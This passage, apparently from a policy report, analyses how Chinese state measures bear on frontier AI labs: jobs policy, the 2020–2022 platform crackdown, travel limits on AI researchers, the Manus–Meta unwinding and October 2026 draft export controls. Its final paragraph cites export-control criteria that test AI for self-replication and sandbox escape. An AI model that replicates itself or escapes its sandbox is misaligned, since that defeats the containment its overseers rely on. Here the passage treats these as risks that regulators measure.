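The published measures restrict the use of AI in workplaces, so a laboratory could train a much more capable model without triggering any of them. The only research they cover is surveys and studies of how AI affects employment. Even the risk assessments seem intended mainly to prepare help for displaced workers, since Rai's account doesn't mention any power to reject a project. Officials would have to go well beyond these measures to apply concerns about unemployment seriously to AI research, but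 if they did, they might object to a model because it could replace too many people.

### What a shrinking workforce can absorb

The government promotes wider use of AI more actively than any other part of its AI policy, with national targets and deadlines. If fear of unemployment were holding back AGI, we would expect the strictest limits to be on using AI at work, because that is where people lose their jobs. The government's caution about labour-intensive industries is a fairly mild exception to its policy of promoting AI use.

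China faces decades of ageing, which is the usual explanation for why its government would want automation even if it worries about unemployment. The country's working population was 851 million in 2025, 0.8% less than in 2024, according to RANE's *China Plans to Stabilize Employment in an Age of Change* (2026). That is a loss of about seven million people. If AI takes over the work of people who are retiring anyway, factories can keep producing without anyone losing a job.

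This is reasonable, but the people retiring and the people looking for work have different skills. Even if robots replace only retiring welders, a language model that does the work of a junior accountant harms new accounting graduates. The entry-level jobs that Qiu expects AI to take are the ones graduates need. The government doesn't act as if workers were scarce everywhere. The Standard's *China issues five year employment plan vows to keep job market stable* reports that the government promises in the plan to stabilise jobs in textiles, light manufacturing and construction, and to create more in care for the elderly, childcare and tourism.

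The demographic argument also works only while automation stays limited. If the working population keeps shrinking by 0.8% a year, it will lose about 34 million people over five years. If AI replaced the equivalent of a tenth of today's working population in that time, it would displace about 85 million, two and a half times as many. With AGI the figure might be much higher. Qiu's comparison with the steam engine also holds only while automation is limited. Workers replaced by earlier machines could move to jobs that machines couldn't do, but after AGI, displaced workers might find only physical or personal work, and perhaps not enough of it.

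Some people building the technology share this worry. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, warned at the government-organised World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that most jobs may eventually disappear. He expected this to happen within ten to twenty years. DeepSeek released its V4 models the following April, so officials had evidently not taken his warning, or their own employment figures, as a reason to stop the company.

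In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, recommends better social welfare and a reform of household registration, the system that ties many public services to a person's place of origin. Both measures would help people cope with losing a job without slowing AI.

His other proposal comes closer to limiting the technology itself. In *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业*, Cai (2025) wants laws and policies to steer developers away from AI designed to replace workers and toward AI that creates jobs. He argues that there are ways to raise productivity besides employing fewer people, and that innovation has other purposes besides productivity.

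This would be hard to apply to frontier models. A regulator can tell a factory owner to buy machines that help workers, because the regulator can usually see what a machine does. But laboratories train one general model for many purposes, and the ability that helps a programmer work faster also lets her employer hire fewer programmers. To prevent replacement at the design stage, regulators would have to hold back the model's general ability, and the October guidelines give them no means to do that.

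### The closest thing to a limit on capability

Of the measures officials have taken to protect jobs, the robotaxi freeze of late 2024 came closest to limiting what AI can do, rather than which workers it may replace. If it was as broad as the later suspension, companies couldn't start new road tests for several months, which may have slowed improvements to their driving systems. But it affected only one specialised kind of AI, and it ended before the industry had lost more than about six months.

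Official caution about automating labour-intensive industries could still reduce laboratories' revenue. The loss is probably small for now, since textile factories are unlikely to be major customers for language models. It would be much larger if officials extended the same caution to programming, customer service and office work, where language models are more useful. That would also conflict directly with AI Plus's targets.

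For now, officials have a reason to leave research alone and deal with unemployment later. Zhang Dandan points out that companies need time to put a new capability into wide use, and that the government can use that time to prepare. Robotaxis fit her argument because each car has to be built and licensed, and regulators can stop licensing more if drivers get angry. An AGI that did office work would be software, which a company could install in thousands of offices within days. The government would then have much less time to react, and it might find limiting the models themselves more attractive than it does now.

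## The 2020–2022 crackdown on internet platforms and its reversal

Chinese officials could restrain an AI laboratory directly without new powers. Between 2020 and 2022, they halted the world's largest share listing, fined two of the country's best-known internet companies and wiped out most of the private tutoring industry. This platform crackdown was not aimed at AI, and officials backed away from it when growth weakened and ChatGPT appeared. But most leading Chinese AI laboratories are also private firms, and their founders and investors saw how quickly the Party could turn on companies it had praised.

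### Jack Ma's speech and the Ant Group listing

By 2020 Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, had a large consumer loan business. Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and Ant, spoke at a finance conference in Shanghai on 24 October 2020, the day after Ant set the price of its shares. According to Interconnected's unofficial translation, he compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on banks' capital, to a club for old people and accused banks of thinking like pawnshops. He argued that China's problem was the lack of a proper financial system, so there was little point in worrying about risks to the system. He said that good innovation fears only "yesterday's way to regulate".

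Ant planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November, raising at least 221.1 billion yuan ($32.9 billion) at a valuation of 2.1 trillion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Bourses Halt Ant's Blockbuster IPO Days Before Trading Debut*. On 2 November, the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives, China Daily reported. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, and the Hong Kong listing was halted too.

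The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites two articles of the listing rules, but no violation by Ant. Its stated reasons are the summons and a change in the regulation of financial technology, after which Ant "may no longer meet" the conditions for listing. Regulators had therefore created the grounds for the suspension. Liu Junhai, a law professor at Renmin University, told Yicai Global that the decision was fair, legitimate and predictable. It may have been lawful, but investors could hardly have predicted it, since it came two days before trading was due to begin.

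### Alibaba, private tutoring and Didi

In December 2020 China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), began investigating Alibaba. According to the law firm CMS's *SAMR Imposed Record Fine on Alibaba for Abuse of Dominant Position* (2021), Alibaba had more than half the market for online retail platforms. Since 2015 it had stopped merchants from opening shops on competing sites. SAMR ruled that this broke Article 17 of the Anti-Monopoly Law, and on 10 April 2021 it fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion).

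Alibaba's fine was three times the previous record, which the American chipmaker Qualcomm paid in 2015, according to Caixin Global (2021). But it was only 4% of Alibaba's 2019 domestic sales, and the law allowed up to 10%, or about 45 billion yuan. Alibaba accepted the fine "with sincerity" and had to file compliance reports for three years.

The order against private tutoring did far more damage. On 24 July 2021 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council told companies that taught school subjects to become non-profit organisations, and barred them from raising money on the stock market. They aimed to reduce the pressure on pupils and the cost to parents. Unlike the Alibaba fine, the order didn't depend on showing that any company had broken the law. Carnegie Endowment researchers, citing tutoring as their example, write that the government showed little hesitation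 in decimating industries worth tens of billions of dollars. Yu Minhong, the founder of New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, said the company had dismissed 60,000 people that year.

Didi, the ride-hailing company, listed in New York at the end of June 2021, reportedly after officials had warned it to wait. On 2 July the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of the company, and it then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. By the end of the year Didi had announced that it would leave the New York exchange. In July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022) puts the company's fine at more than 4% of its annual revenue, close to the 5% maximum under the Personal Information Protection Law.

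The CAC's explanation, which Webster (2022) translated in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*, lists 16 violations, such as collecting 107 million items of facial recognition data that Didi didn't need. The CAC also relied on the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. The Data Security Law and the privacy law took effect only after the review had begun, but the CAC said that Didi had kept breaking them. It also accused Didi of endangering national security and "feigning compliance", but it kept the details of the security charges secret, so outsiders can't judge them.

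### Why the party-state turned on the platforms

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who wrote *High Wire* (2024), a book about the crackdown, argues in an interview with The Wire China that regulators had strong, legitimate reasons to act in each case. She considers it too simple to conclude, as many observers did, that the Party was afraid of private power.

Ant is her best example. The central bank had seen private financial groups with opaque ownership collapse, and would have had to rescue Ant if the company failed. It had been tightening its supervision since 2018 and had issued new draft rules in the summer of 2020, months before Ma's speech. It wanted Ant to hold more capital so that the company couldn't lend state banks' money without bearing any of the risk. Meanwhile, Ant dropped "Financial" from its name and presented itself to investors as a technology company. This history explains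 why regulators wanted stricter rules for Ant, but not why they let it price its shares before stopping the sale. Ma's public attack on them is a plausible reason for the timing.

If antitrust and financial risk were the main reasons for the crackdown, AI laboratories have little to fear. They don't hold people's savings, and they compete fiercely with one another. The competition authority might step in if, say, Alibaba forced its cloud customers to use only Qwen, but it would have no reason to limit model training.

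The case against Didi suggests a different risk. If the CAC was mainly worried about data leaving the country, we would expect officials to interfere when a laboratory lists abroad, takes foreign investors or sells itself to a foreign company. That could cost the laboratory money, but officials would not object to a very capable model that stayed in China.

If fear of private power drove the crackdown, the implications for AGI would be much more serious, because a laboratory would attract more attention the closer it came to success. Ma's treatment supports this explanation, since he had to give up control of Ant, which now has no controlling shareholder. But Huawei and the carmaker BYD are also large private companies, and officials have courted them. The tutoring companies had no comparable power and suffered most. Size and independence therefore don't fully explain whom officials attacked.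 Whether the leadership thought a company's products were good for the country seems to have mattered at least as much, and officials might well see AGI as more like Huawei's chips than Ant's loans.

Angela Zhang attributes the crackdown to how Chinese agencies work. Officials answer to their superiors, not to voters, and courts do little to restrain them. While the leadership favoured internet companies, agencies were too lenient, even when competitors complained. When the leadership signalled a change in late 2020, every agency tried to prove its loyalty and expand its authority, and companies hardly resisted. Her account explains why so many agencies acted at once, on such different grounds. It also implies that AI companies will enjoy lenient treatment for years and could then lose it within weeks.

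Her explanation doesn't cover why the leadership changed its mind. The Carnegie Endowment researchers think it did so because it felt strong enough. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021 and Chinese companies dominated facial recognition, which led many in the Party to believe that the country could withstand the damage from the crackdown and had largely caught up with the United States in AI.

### Controls that remained after the campaign

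The campaign left the party-state with more ways to influence a company before it does anything wrong. One is the "golden share", a small stake that a government investor buys in a company in return for a seat on its board. According to Angela Zhang, golden shares started with video apps, which needed a licence from the CAC and could get one more easily if they had a government investor. The government's board member mainly monitors content and helps appoint an editor, but can also veto some decisions, including mergers and share listings. With such a veto, officials could have stopped Didi from listing in New York.

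As of April 2024, she said, the government held golden shares only in social media companies, and she warned against overstating the shares' power. ByteDance is one of these companies, but the government's stake is in the Chinese subsidiary that holds its video licence, so it doesn't automatically give officials a say in how ByteDance trains models.

Party committees are older and much more common. The Party's constitution requires a Party organisation in any company with at least three Party members, and company law obliges the firm to accommodate its activities. In a private firm, the committee is supposed to promote Party policy and see that the company obeys the law, but it doesn't formally run the business. A committee at an AI laboratory could tell officials early about a breakthrough, though they would probably hear of it anyway.

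The CAC also kept its power to review data security. Since February 2022, platforms with data on more than a million users, which would include any popular chatbot, have had to pass a review before listing abroad. Securities regulators added their own checks on foreign listings in 2023. These controls matter most to start-ups that need outside money, such as Zhipu. DeepSeek did not need to list while its parent company, High-Flyer, funded its research.

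Officials can also summon a company's managers, as they did with Ma. The CAC's statement on Didi puts such talks first in a list of measures that ends with closing websites, removing apps and punishing individuals. A summons requires no court case or finding of guilt. The 2023 rules on generative AI let laboratories train models without approval, but that exemption would help little if officials privately told a founder to stop.

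### What the crackdown cost

The best estimate of the damage comes from a 2025 study by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, which they summarize in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*. Using data from 2020 to 2022, they compared 41 industries closely connected to companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance with 127 that weren't. After China introduced antitrust guidelines for platforms on 7 February 2021, the number of monthly investments in the connected industries fell by 22.66% relative to the others, with the largest drop in early-stage funding, and the number of new firms fell by 17.37%.

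This comparison filters out anything that affected all industries equally, as a nationwide recession might. Suppose investments fell by 30% in the connected industries and by 10% in the others. The connected industries would then have 70 investments for every 100 before, instead of the 90 they would have had if they had followed the other industries. That is a relative fall of about 22%.

The study could overstate the damage the guidelines did, because pandemic lockdowns may have hurt platform businesses more than manufacturers. It would also overstate the loss to the economy as a whole if investors moved their money from shopping apps to factories. But it could understate the total effect of the crackdown, because the Ant suspension and the Alibaba investigation came before the guidelines and may already have frightened investors.

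The crackdown could even have helped AI by moving money between industries. Angela Zhang says in Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More…* that it led private and state-backed investors to focus more on "hard tech". In its summary of her book, the National Committee on U.S.–China Relations (NCUSCR, 2024) describes hard tech as the technologies China needs to match the United States. However, the state's role in investment was already growing before the crackdown. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* found that government venture capital surged after 2014 and began growing faster than private venture capital.

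Total venture investment in China has declined since 2021 and fell another 32% in 2024, to $33 billion, according to Groenewegen-Lau's *DeepSeek’s success masks China’s weakening innovation model*. China's venture capital market was one and a half times the size of Europe's in 2020 but two thirds the size in 2024. Groenewegen-Lau, who works at MERICS, a German research institute on China, blames the decline on a combination of the crackdown, weak growth and American restrictions.

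The dates partly separate these causes. The decline began more than a year before the American chip controls of October 2022, so those controls can't have started it, though the crackdown or the pandemic could have. By 2024 the crackdown had been over for about two years, so weak growth and the conflict with Washington are more likely reasons for that year's fall. American venture capitalists have been barred from investing in Chinese AI since 2025, so fear of the Party can now discourage only Chinese investors and those from other countries.

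A much-quoted figure for the fall in new companies is best ignored, because it comes from IT Juzi, a data company whose founder says it records only selected firms. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the number had fallen from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023, which Fortune (2024) described as a collapse. *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year* (Xu, 2024) cites a different company's count, in which the number of firms that received private equity investment fell by 36% over the same period. That is still a large fall, though the period includes two years before the crackdown.

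It is much harder to tell whether the crackdown set back AI research. Alibaba's fine alone can't have set back its research, since it was less than 5% of the 380 billion yuan the company promised in 2025 for cloud and AI hardware. Technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value in total, according to Project Syndicate. That could have made it harder for them to attract researchers with shares, but it didn't reduce their budgets by the same amount.

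The crackdown also coincided with OpenAI's progress from GPT-3 to ChatGPT. Chinese companies might have kept up better without the crackdown, but they had been concentrating on facial recognition and surveillance since well before 2020, with the government's encouragement. DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023, so the crackdown evidently didn't deter every ambitious founder.

### From the crackdown to the February 2025 meeting

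By the end of 2022 the leadership had good reasons to stop the crackdown. Economic growth had fallen to 3.1%, people were protesting against pandemic controls, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind. Regulators also became more cautious. When they published draft rules on video games in December 2023, share prices fell much more than they had expected. Angela Zhang said in April 2024 that an agency now had to be "extremely cautious" and that aggressive action against any large AI company was highly unlikely.

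Ma returned gradually. In December 2024 he addressed Ant for the first time since the failed listing and predicted a future driven by AI, according to Zhou's *Jack Ma makes rare speech at Ant Group’s 20th anniversary* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

On 17 February 2025, Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate took the meeting and its coverage in state media as a clear signal that the crackdown was over. But the best seats went to hardware makers such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD, and the Skeptic warned that attention from the leadership "rarely ends well". Ma had received such attention before the crackdown, when Premier Li Keqiang invited him to exclusive meetings in 2013 and praised Alibaba for creating jobs.

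The National People's Congress Standing Committee passed the Private Economy Promotion Law, which took effect on 20 May 2025, on 30 April. The law promises private companies equal treatment in the market, forbids officials to impose illegal fines and supports capable companies in leading major national research projects. It also requires private companies to support the Party's leadership.

The law may protect a company from a local government that imposes fines because it is short of money. It would probably offer little protection in another national crackdown. Officials used existing competition and listing rules against Alibaba and Ant, and the tutoring order came partly from the Party's central office, which Chinese courts can't overrule.

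The reversal therefore looks more like a long pause in the crackdown than a permanent commitment. According to the Carnegie Endowment researchers, the leadership has regained its confidence in Chinese technology since R1, while the economy has stayed weak. If growth recovered and Chinese models caught up with American ones, both conditions for the earlier crackdown would be back. Regulators might be more careful because they remember the damage, but they would still have to follow the leadership.

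Officials have also begun to supervise DeepSeek before any conflict arises. ORCA, an Indian research group on China, thinks the Party wants to avoid "another Jack Ma situation" by keeping the company under its influence from the start. Authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screen investors before allowing them to meet its managers. Officials have tightened their control over AI staff and foreign takeovers as well.

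### A private laboratory close to AGI

If a private laboratory told the government that it expected to reach AGI within a year, officials could stop it almost immediately. They could summon the founder, suspend the company's chatbot, block its next share sale or tell its data centre not to supply it. Regulators halted a listing worth more than $30 billion one day after summoning Ma.

But officials would have a strong reason not to use this power to shut the laboratory down. Doing so might let an American company reach AGI first, whereas stopping Ant didn't give the United States an advantage in anything the leadership cared much about. Officials would be more likely to take control of the laboratory by putting their own people on its board and deciding who could invest in it and use its models. This might slow research if they insisted on approving every experiment, or speed it up if they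 gave the laboratory other companies' chips.

Even if officials never intervene, investors have to consider the possibility that they will. An investor might think a laboratory has a one-in-ten chance of reaching AGI, which would make her shares worth 50 times what she paid, and that otherwise she will lose everything. Her expected payout is five times her investment. If she also thinks there is an even chance that the party-state would take over a successful laboratory and leave her with nothing, her expected payout falls to two and a half times her investment. She may still invest, but she will pay less for the shares, and the laboratory will have less money for chips.

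Founders may adjust their plans too. Rong and colleagues found that new companies in the affected industries became less likely to copy the big platforms' business models. The Carnegie Endowment researchers suggest that AI companies may now hesitate to depart from the Party's unwritten expectations, including on the safety of frontier models. But Liang and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin have spoken openly about pursuing AGI despite what happened to Ma's listing. The threat of another crackdown probably has more effect on how much money they can raise and on whether they would tell anyone if they got close to AGI.

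## Travel limits on AI staff and the sale of Manus to Meta

In April 2026 Chinese officials ordered Meta to give up Manus, an AI start-up it had bought four months earlier. Manus had started in China but had since moved to Singapore. That spring Bloomberg also reported that leading AI researchers at private Chinese companies needed permission to travel abroad. Neither measure stops a laboratory from training a model, and both help keep technology and skilled people in China. But they also give founders and engineers a reason to leave before officials take an interest in them.

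### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet, writes reports and does other tasks for users. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, traces it to Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022. Engineers there reportedly built the early version of Manus. Around 2023, the founder, Xiao Hong, set up a Singapore company of the same name, which became Manus's official developer.

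Manus opened to invited users in March 2025 and grew quickly. That spring, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. In mid-2025, Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and laid off staff in China (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and said its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million.

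Investors call this kind of move "Singapore-washing". According to *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026), founders hoped it would free them from interference by both Beijing and Washington. The American government limits investment in Chinese AI companies, and the Chinese government limits what technology those companies can take abroad.

On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which the press put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) notes that the deal closed that month and that Meta had integrated Manus's operations by the time China intervened, so regulators had to undo a completed sale.

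### The legal grounds

On 8 January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with China's rules on export controls, technology transfers, outbound investment, data and acquisitions. The National Development and Reform Commission opened a security review the same month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. On 27 April the commission's review office prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to withdraw from it. The announcement, which Crellin (2026) describes in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* as a one-line statement, gave no reasons.

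The office used foreign investment rules, in force since 2021, that cover foreigners gaining control of companies in sensitive fields, including key technologies and important internet services. Chinese law also covers investment made "indirectly", so an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one can count as foreign investment in China. Chambers' analysis suggests that officials treated Manus's technology, team and Chinese origins as one continuing "project", which stayed Chinese wherever the company was registered. This is plausible, but officials have never explained which parts of Manus they considered Chinese. The decision can't be appealed.

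The commerce ministry never publicly found that Manus had broken export rules. The list of restricted technologies then in force covered some AI, such as speech synthesis and interactive interfaces, but only if it was designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. Kenneth Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, still thinks in *The Meta-Manus deal* that worries about exports of technology and data probably contributed to the decision, and he believes officials also didn't want a leading Chinese AI company to strengthen an American rival. The export controls that the commerce ministry drafted in October 2026 would require a company to register a sale like this one in advance, which according to ChinaTalk (2026) "effectively codifies the Manus case".

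Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls the order the first publicly confirmed use of the security review to unwind a cross-border AI deal. The United States used similar powers to make the Chinese company ByteDance give up control of TikTok's American business, and ByteDance kept less than 20% of that business after a restructuring in early 2026. The American government gave reasons and defended them in court, but the Chinese government did neither.

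### Manus after the order

*Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. About a week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) relayed a report that the early investors, including Tencent, planned to buy it back for $2 billion. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

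On 11 August Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had generated since the sale. The next day, Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported that Tencent and other former shareholders had bought the company back. It is hard to judge how completely Manus and Meta have separated, because Meta's engineers had months to learn how Manus's product worked, and neither deleting files nor a regulator's order can reverse that.

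On 8 October, after the sale to Meta was scrapped, Manus's parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to The Standard's *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit*. The company didn't disclose its valuation. UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped* cites an earlier Bloomberg report that the valuation might have doubled to $4 billion.

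### Who needs permission to travel

While reviewing the sale, officials restricted the movements of two Manus executives. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that officials had questioned the two and advised them not to leave China for the time being. It described this as guidance, not a formal ban, but the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two co-founders from leaving. On 2 April the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter. It is unclear whether the two can travel freely now.

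Other AI staff have faced similar limits, though most of the evidence comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* carries Bloomberg's main report, from May 2026. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* dates the first official advice to March 2025 and says officials were worried about data leaks, stolen technology and foreign companies poaching staff.

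| Date | Who was affected | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Leading AI founders and researchers | Avoid visiting the United States; advice, not a ban | Wall Street Journal report |
| Before May 2026 | Some engineers at private companies | Report plans to travel abroad | Bloomberg, unnamed sources |
| March 2026 | Two Manus executives | Stay in China during the review | Newspaper reports that differ on whether it was a ban |
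| May 2026 | Selected founders, researchers and executives, including some at Alibaba and DeepSeek | Get approval before travelling abroad | Bloomberg, unnamed sources |
| 15 September 2026 | Citizens who break technology-export rules and may endanger security | Officials may forbid them to leave | Published regulation |
| September 2026 | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Get approval, even for short trips | Bloomberg, unnamed sources |

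Bloomberg's sources attribute the approval requirement to "government agencies", without saying which. Officials reportedly choose people for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the industry ministry didn't respond to Bloomberg's questions. It's unclear how many people are affected or how often officials refuse a trip. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site that summarised the September report, writes that officials plan to add more people over time.

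Outsiders can check only one measure, the regulation that took effect on 15 September. According to the translation of Xinhua's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), Article 4 allows the commerce ministry and other central departments to stop citizens from leaving China for violating technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit for such a ban. Officials must normally give the person written reasons, but they can withhold the reasons, or not tell the person about the ban at all, if disclosure could affect national security.

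CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control organisation, thinks Article 4 gives bans like the one reported in the Manus case a clear legal basis, even where nobody has broken a specific export law. But the article's wording requires some kind of violation. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at a Chinese firm, conclude that officials can't use it to stop someone from leaving merely because of their occupation or employer, and that it doesn't create a general exit-permit system. If they are right, the regulation can't be the basis for requiring DeepSeek's researchers to get approval before every trip. If Bloomberg's sources are correct, that requirement rests on something unpublished.

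A violation may not be hard to find, however. A separate State Council regulation on outbound investment, in force since 1 July, prohibits companies from transferring restricted technology by sending technical staff abroad, according to Chambers' *Quick Review on the State Council's New Outbound Investment Regulation*. An engineer who moves to a foreign office with restricted know-how could therefore be part of an illegal export without taking any files. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that only actual cases would show outsiders how widely officials apply the new exit rules (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

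### Limits on foreign money

Officials have also restricted foreign investment, though they dispute how far. Bloomberg also reported, according to Quartz (2026), that around the time of the Manus decision, Chinese agencies told Moonshot and StepFun, another Chinese developer of AI models, to turn away American investors unless they had clearance in advance, and that ByteDance faced similar limits. Deng, in *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’*, reports that Li Chao, the planning commission's spokesman, denied that the commission had ever required Chinese technology companies to refuse foreign investment. The two statements are compatible, because requiring companies to get clearance for foreign investment is different from requiring them to refuse it.

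The new regulation on outbound investment also makes it harder to repeat what Manus did. Freshfields' *PRC's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* lists offshore restructurings, including the "Singapore wash", among the transactions now subject to a security review. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, officials can also examine deals made entirely outside China if the deals may affect China's national security. The state-media account Yuyuan Tantian insisted in *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition* that AI companies could still expand abroad. They probably can, as long as they keep their ownership and core technology within reach of Chinese regulators.

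China's limits on American investors may deprive its laboratories of less money than it seems, because American restrictions would block much of this investment even if China allowed it. Benchmark invested in Manus a few months after the American rules took effect, which shows that some money could still get through.

### Keeping talent and driving it away

Travel limits can help a Chinese laboratory keep its best people. Frontier models depend heavily on knowledge that researchers gain from training runs and don't publish. A researcher who leaves for Meta takes that knowledge with her, and her old laboratory loses her work. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, is not surprised that China wants to prevent such departures when American companies offer salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

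The same limits make it riskier for researchers abroad to return to China. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Walsh says that China has done a "very good job" of bringing researchers back in recent years, but that those who return may now be unable to leave again. He is a knowledgeable observer, but this is only his impression. It would be better to compare how many Chinese researchers return from American universities and laboratories before and after 2026, but it is too early to do so.

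Bloomberg also reported that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers. The way officials choose whom to restrict makes this more likely, because a young engineer who isn't yet important enough for the list can leave freely but may need permission if she stays until she has helped train a famous model. Laboratories would then keep their current stars but lose some of the people who might have replaced them. Extending the limits to spouses and children makes waiting even less attractive.

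Founders who hope to sell to an American company have a similar incentive to develop their product abroad from the beginning, because China's claim on Manus rested on the work done in Beijing before the move. Zhou advises founders to think early about where they do research, who owns the intellectual property and whether key staff can move. He also considers it unrealistic to assume that a valuable AI company can still be sold to a foreign technology firm. The press had put Manus's value at about $500 million in spring 2025, and Meta reportedly paid at least four times as much eight months later. Without buyers like Meta, investors would have to rely on Chinese buyers or a stock-market listing, such as Zhipu's.

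Manus's later fundraising suggests that the damage has been limited so far. Small reported alarm among founders and venture capitalists just after the decision, but Manus raised more than $500 million less than six months later. If the reported valuation is right, its backers consider it worth about twice what Meta paid. Manus is an unusually favourable case, though, because it was famous, it already had a large income, and its new investors may have expected officials to treat it kindly after forcing it back. An unknown start-up with no product would have had a harder time raising money, and the press wouldn't have reported its failure.

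### A guarded asset

These measures are hard to explain as an attempt to restrain AGI. If officials feared what DeepSeek's researchers might build, we would expect them to limit training runs or lines of research. Instead, they limit the researchers' travel, as they have long done with nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies. Blocking Meta's purchase of Manus may even have helped Chinese AI, because a team that would have worked for an American competitor is now independent again, with Chinese shareholders.

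The Manus case is better evidence of China's approach to AI in general than of its approach to AGI. Zhou describes the company's core technology as an agent system that coordinates several models. Such a system is useful for business, but building one is different from training a frontier model. Officials could have protected it to support exports and jobs without having an opinion about AGI. The reported travel limits are more relevant to AGI because they cover people at DeepSeek and Alibaba, which do train frontier models.

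Officials also didn't have to choose between control and national power in the Manus case, because keeping the company served both. Travel limits may force that choice if laboratories start losing recruits or can't persuade researchers abroad to return. Bloomberg's September report suggests that, for now, officials worry more about researchers leaving China than about those abroad staying away.

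## The October 2026 draft export controls on frontier models

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, a draft rule that would require companies to get a licence before sending their most advanced AI technology, including models, abroad. Licensing could interfere with the publication of open weights, which has won Chinese laboratories users worldwide. But open releases would receive almost automatic approval, and the draft doesn't limit what laboratories may train in China.

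### A draft list and a duty already in force

Most of the announcement is a proposal to add 40 technologies to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Companies could not export a prohibited technology and would need a licence to export a restricted one. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, counts 6 prohibitions and 17 restrictions among the AI entries.

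The commerce ministry has revised the catalogue regularly since 2001. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, and in July 2025 it added battery technologies. The introduction to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) takes the battery entries as a sign that China is confident of leading the world in that field. If that is right, the AI entries suggest that officials now think the country has models worth protecting.

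The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including for exports they had begun but not finished. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses someone abroad to use it, or lets a foreign owner take control of it, and the ministry can add other cases. According to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), the company must report the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value.

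Registration gives officials advance notice of a transfer but is not a request for permission. ChinaTalk found no precedent for registration in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks Beijing is collecting data to decide what to license.

### Hacking tools and core data

One proposed ban covers AI technology that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if the technology meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in his newsletter AI Under Heaven that the criteria include success at self-replication and at escaping sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test software. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities could be exported with a licence, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026),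 an analysis by the American law firm Akin.

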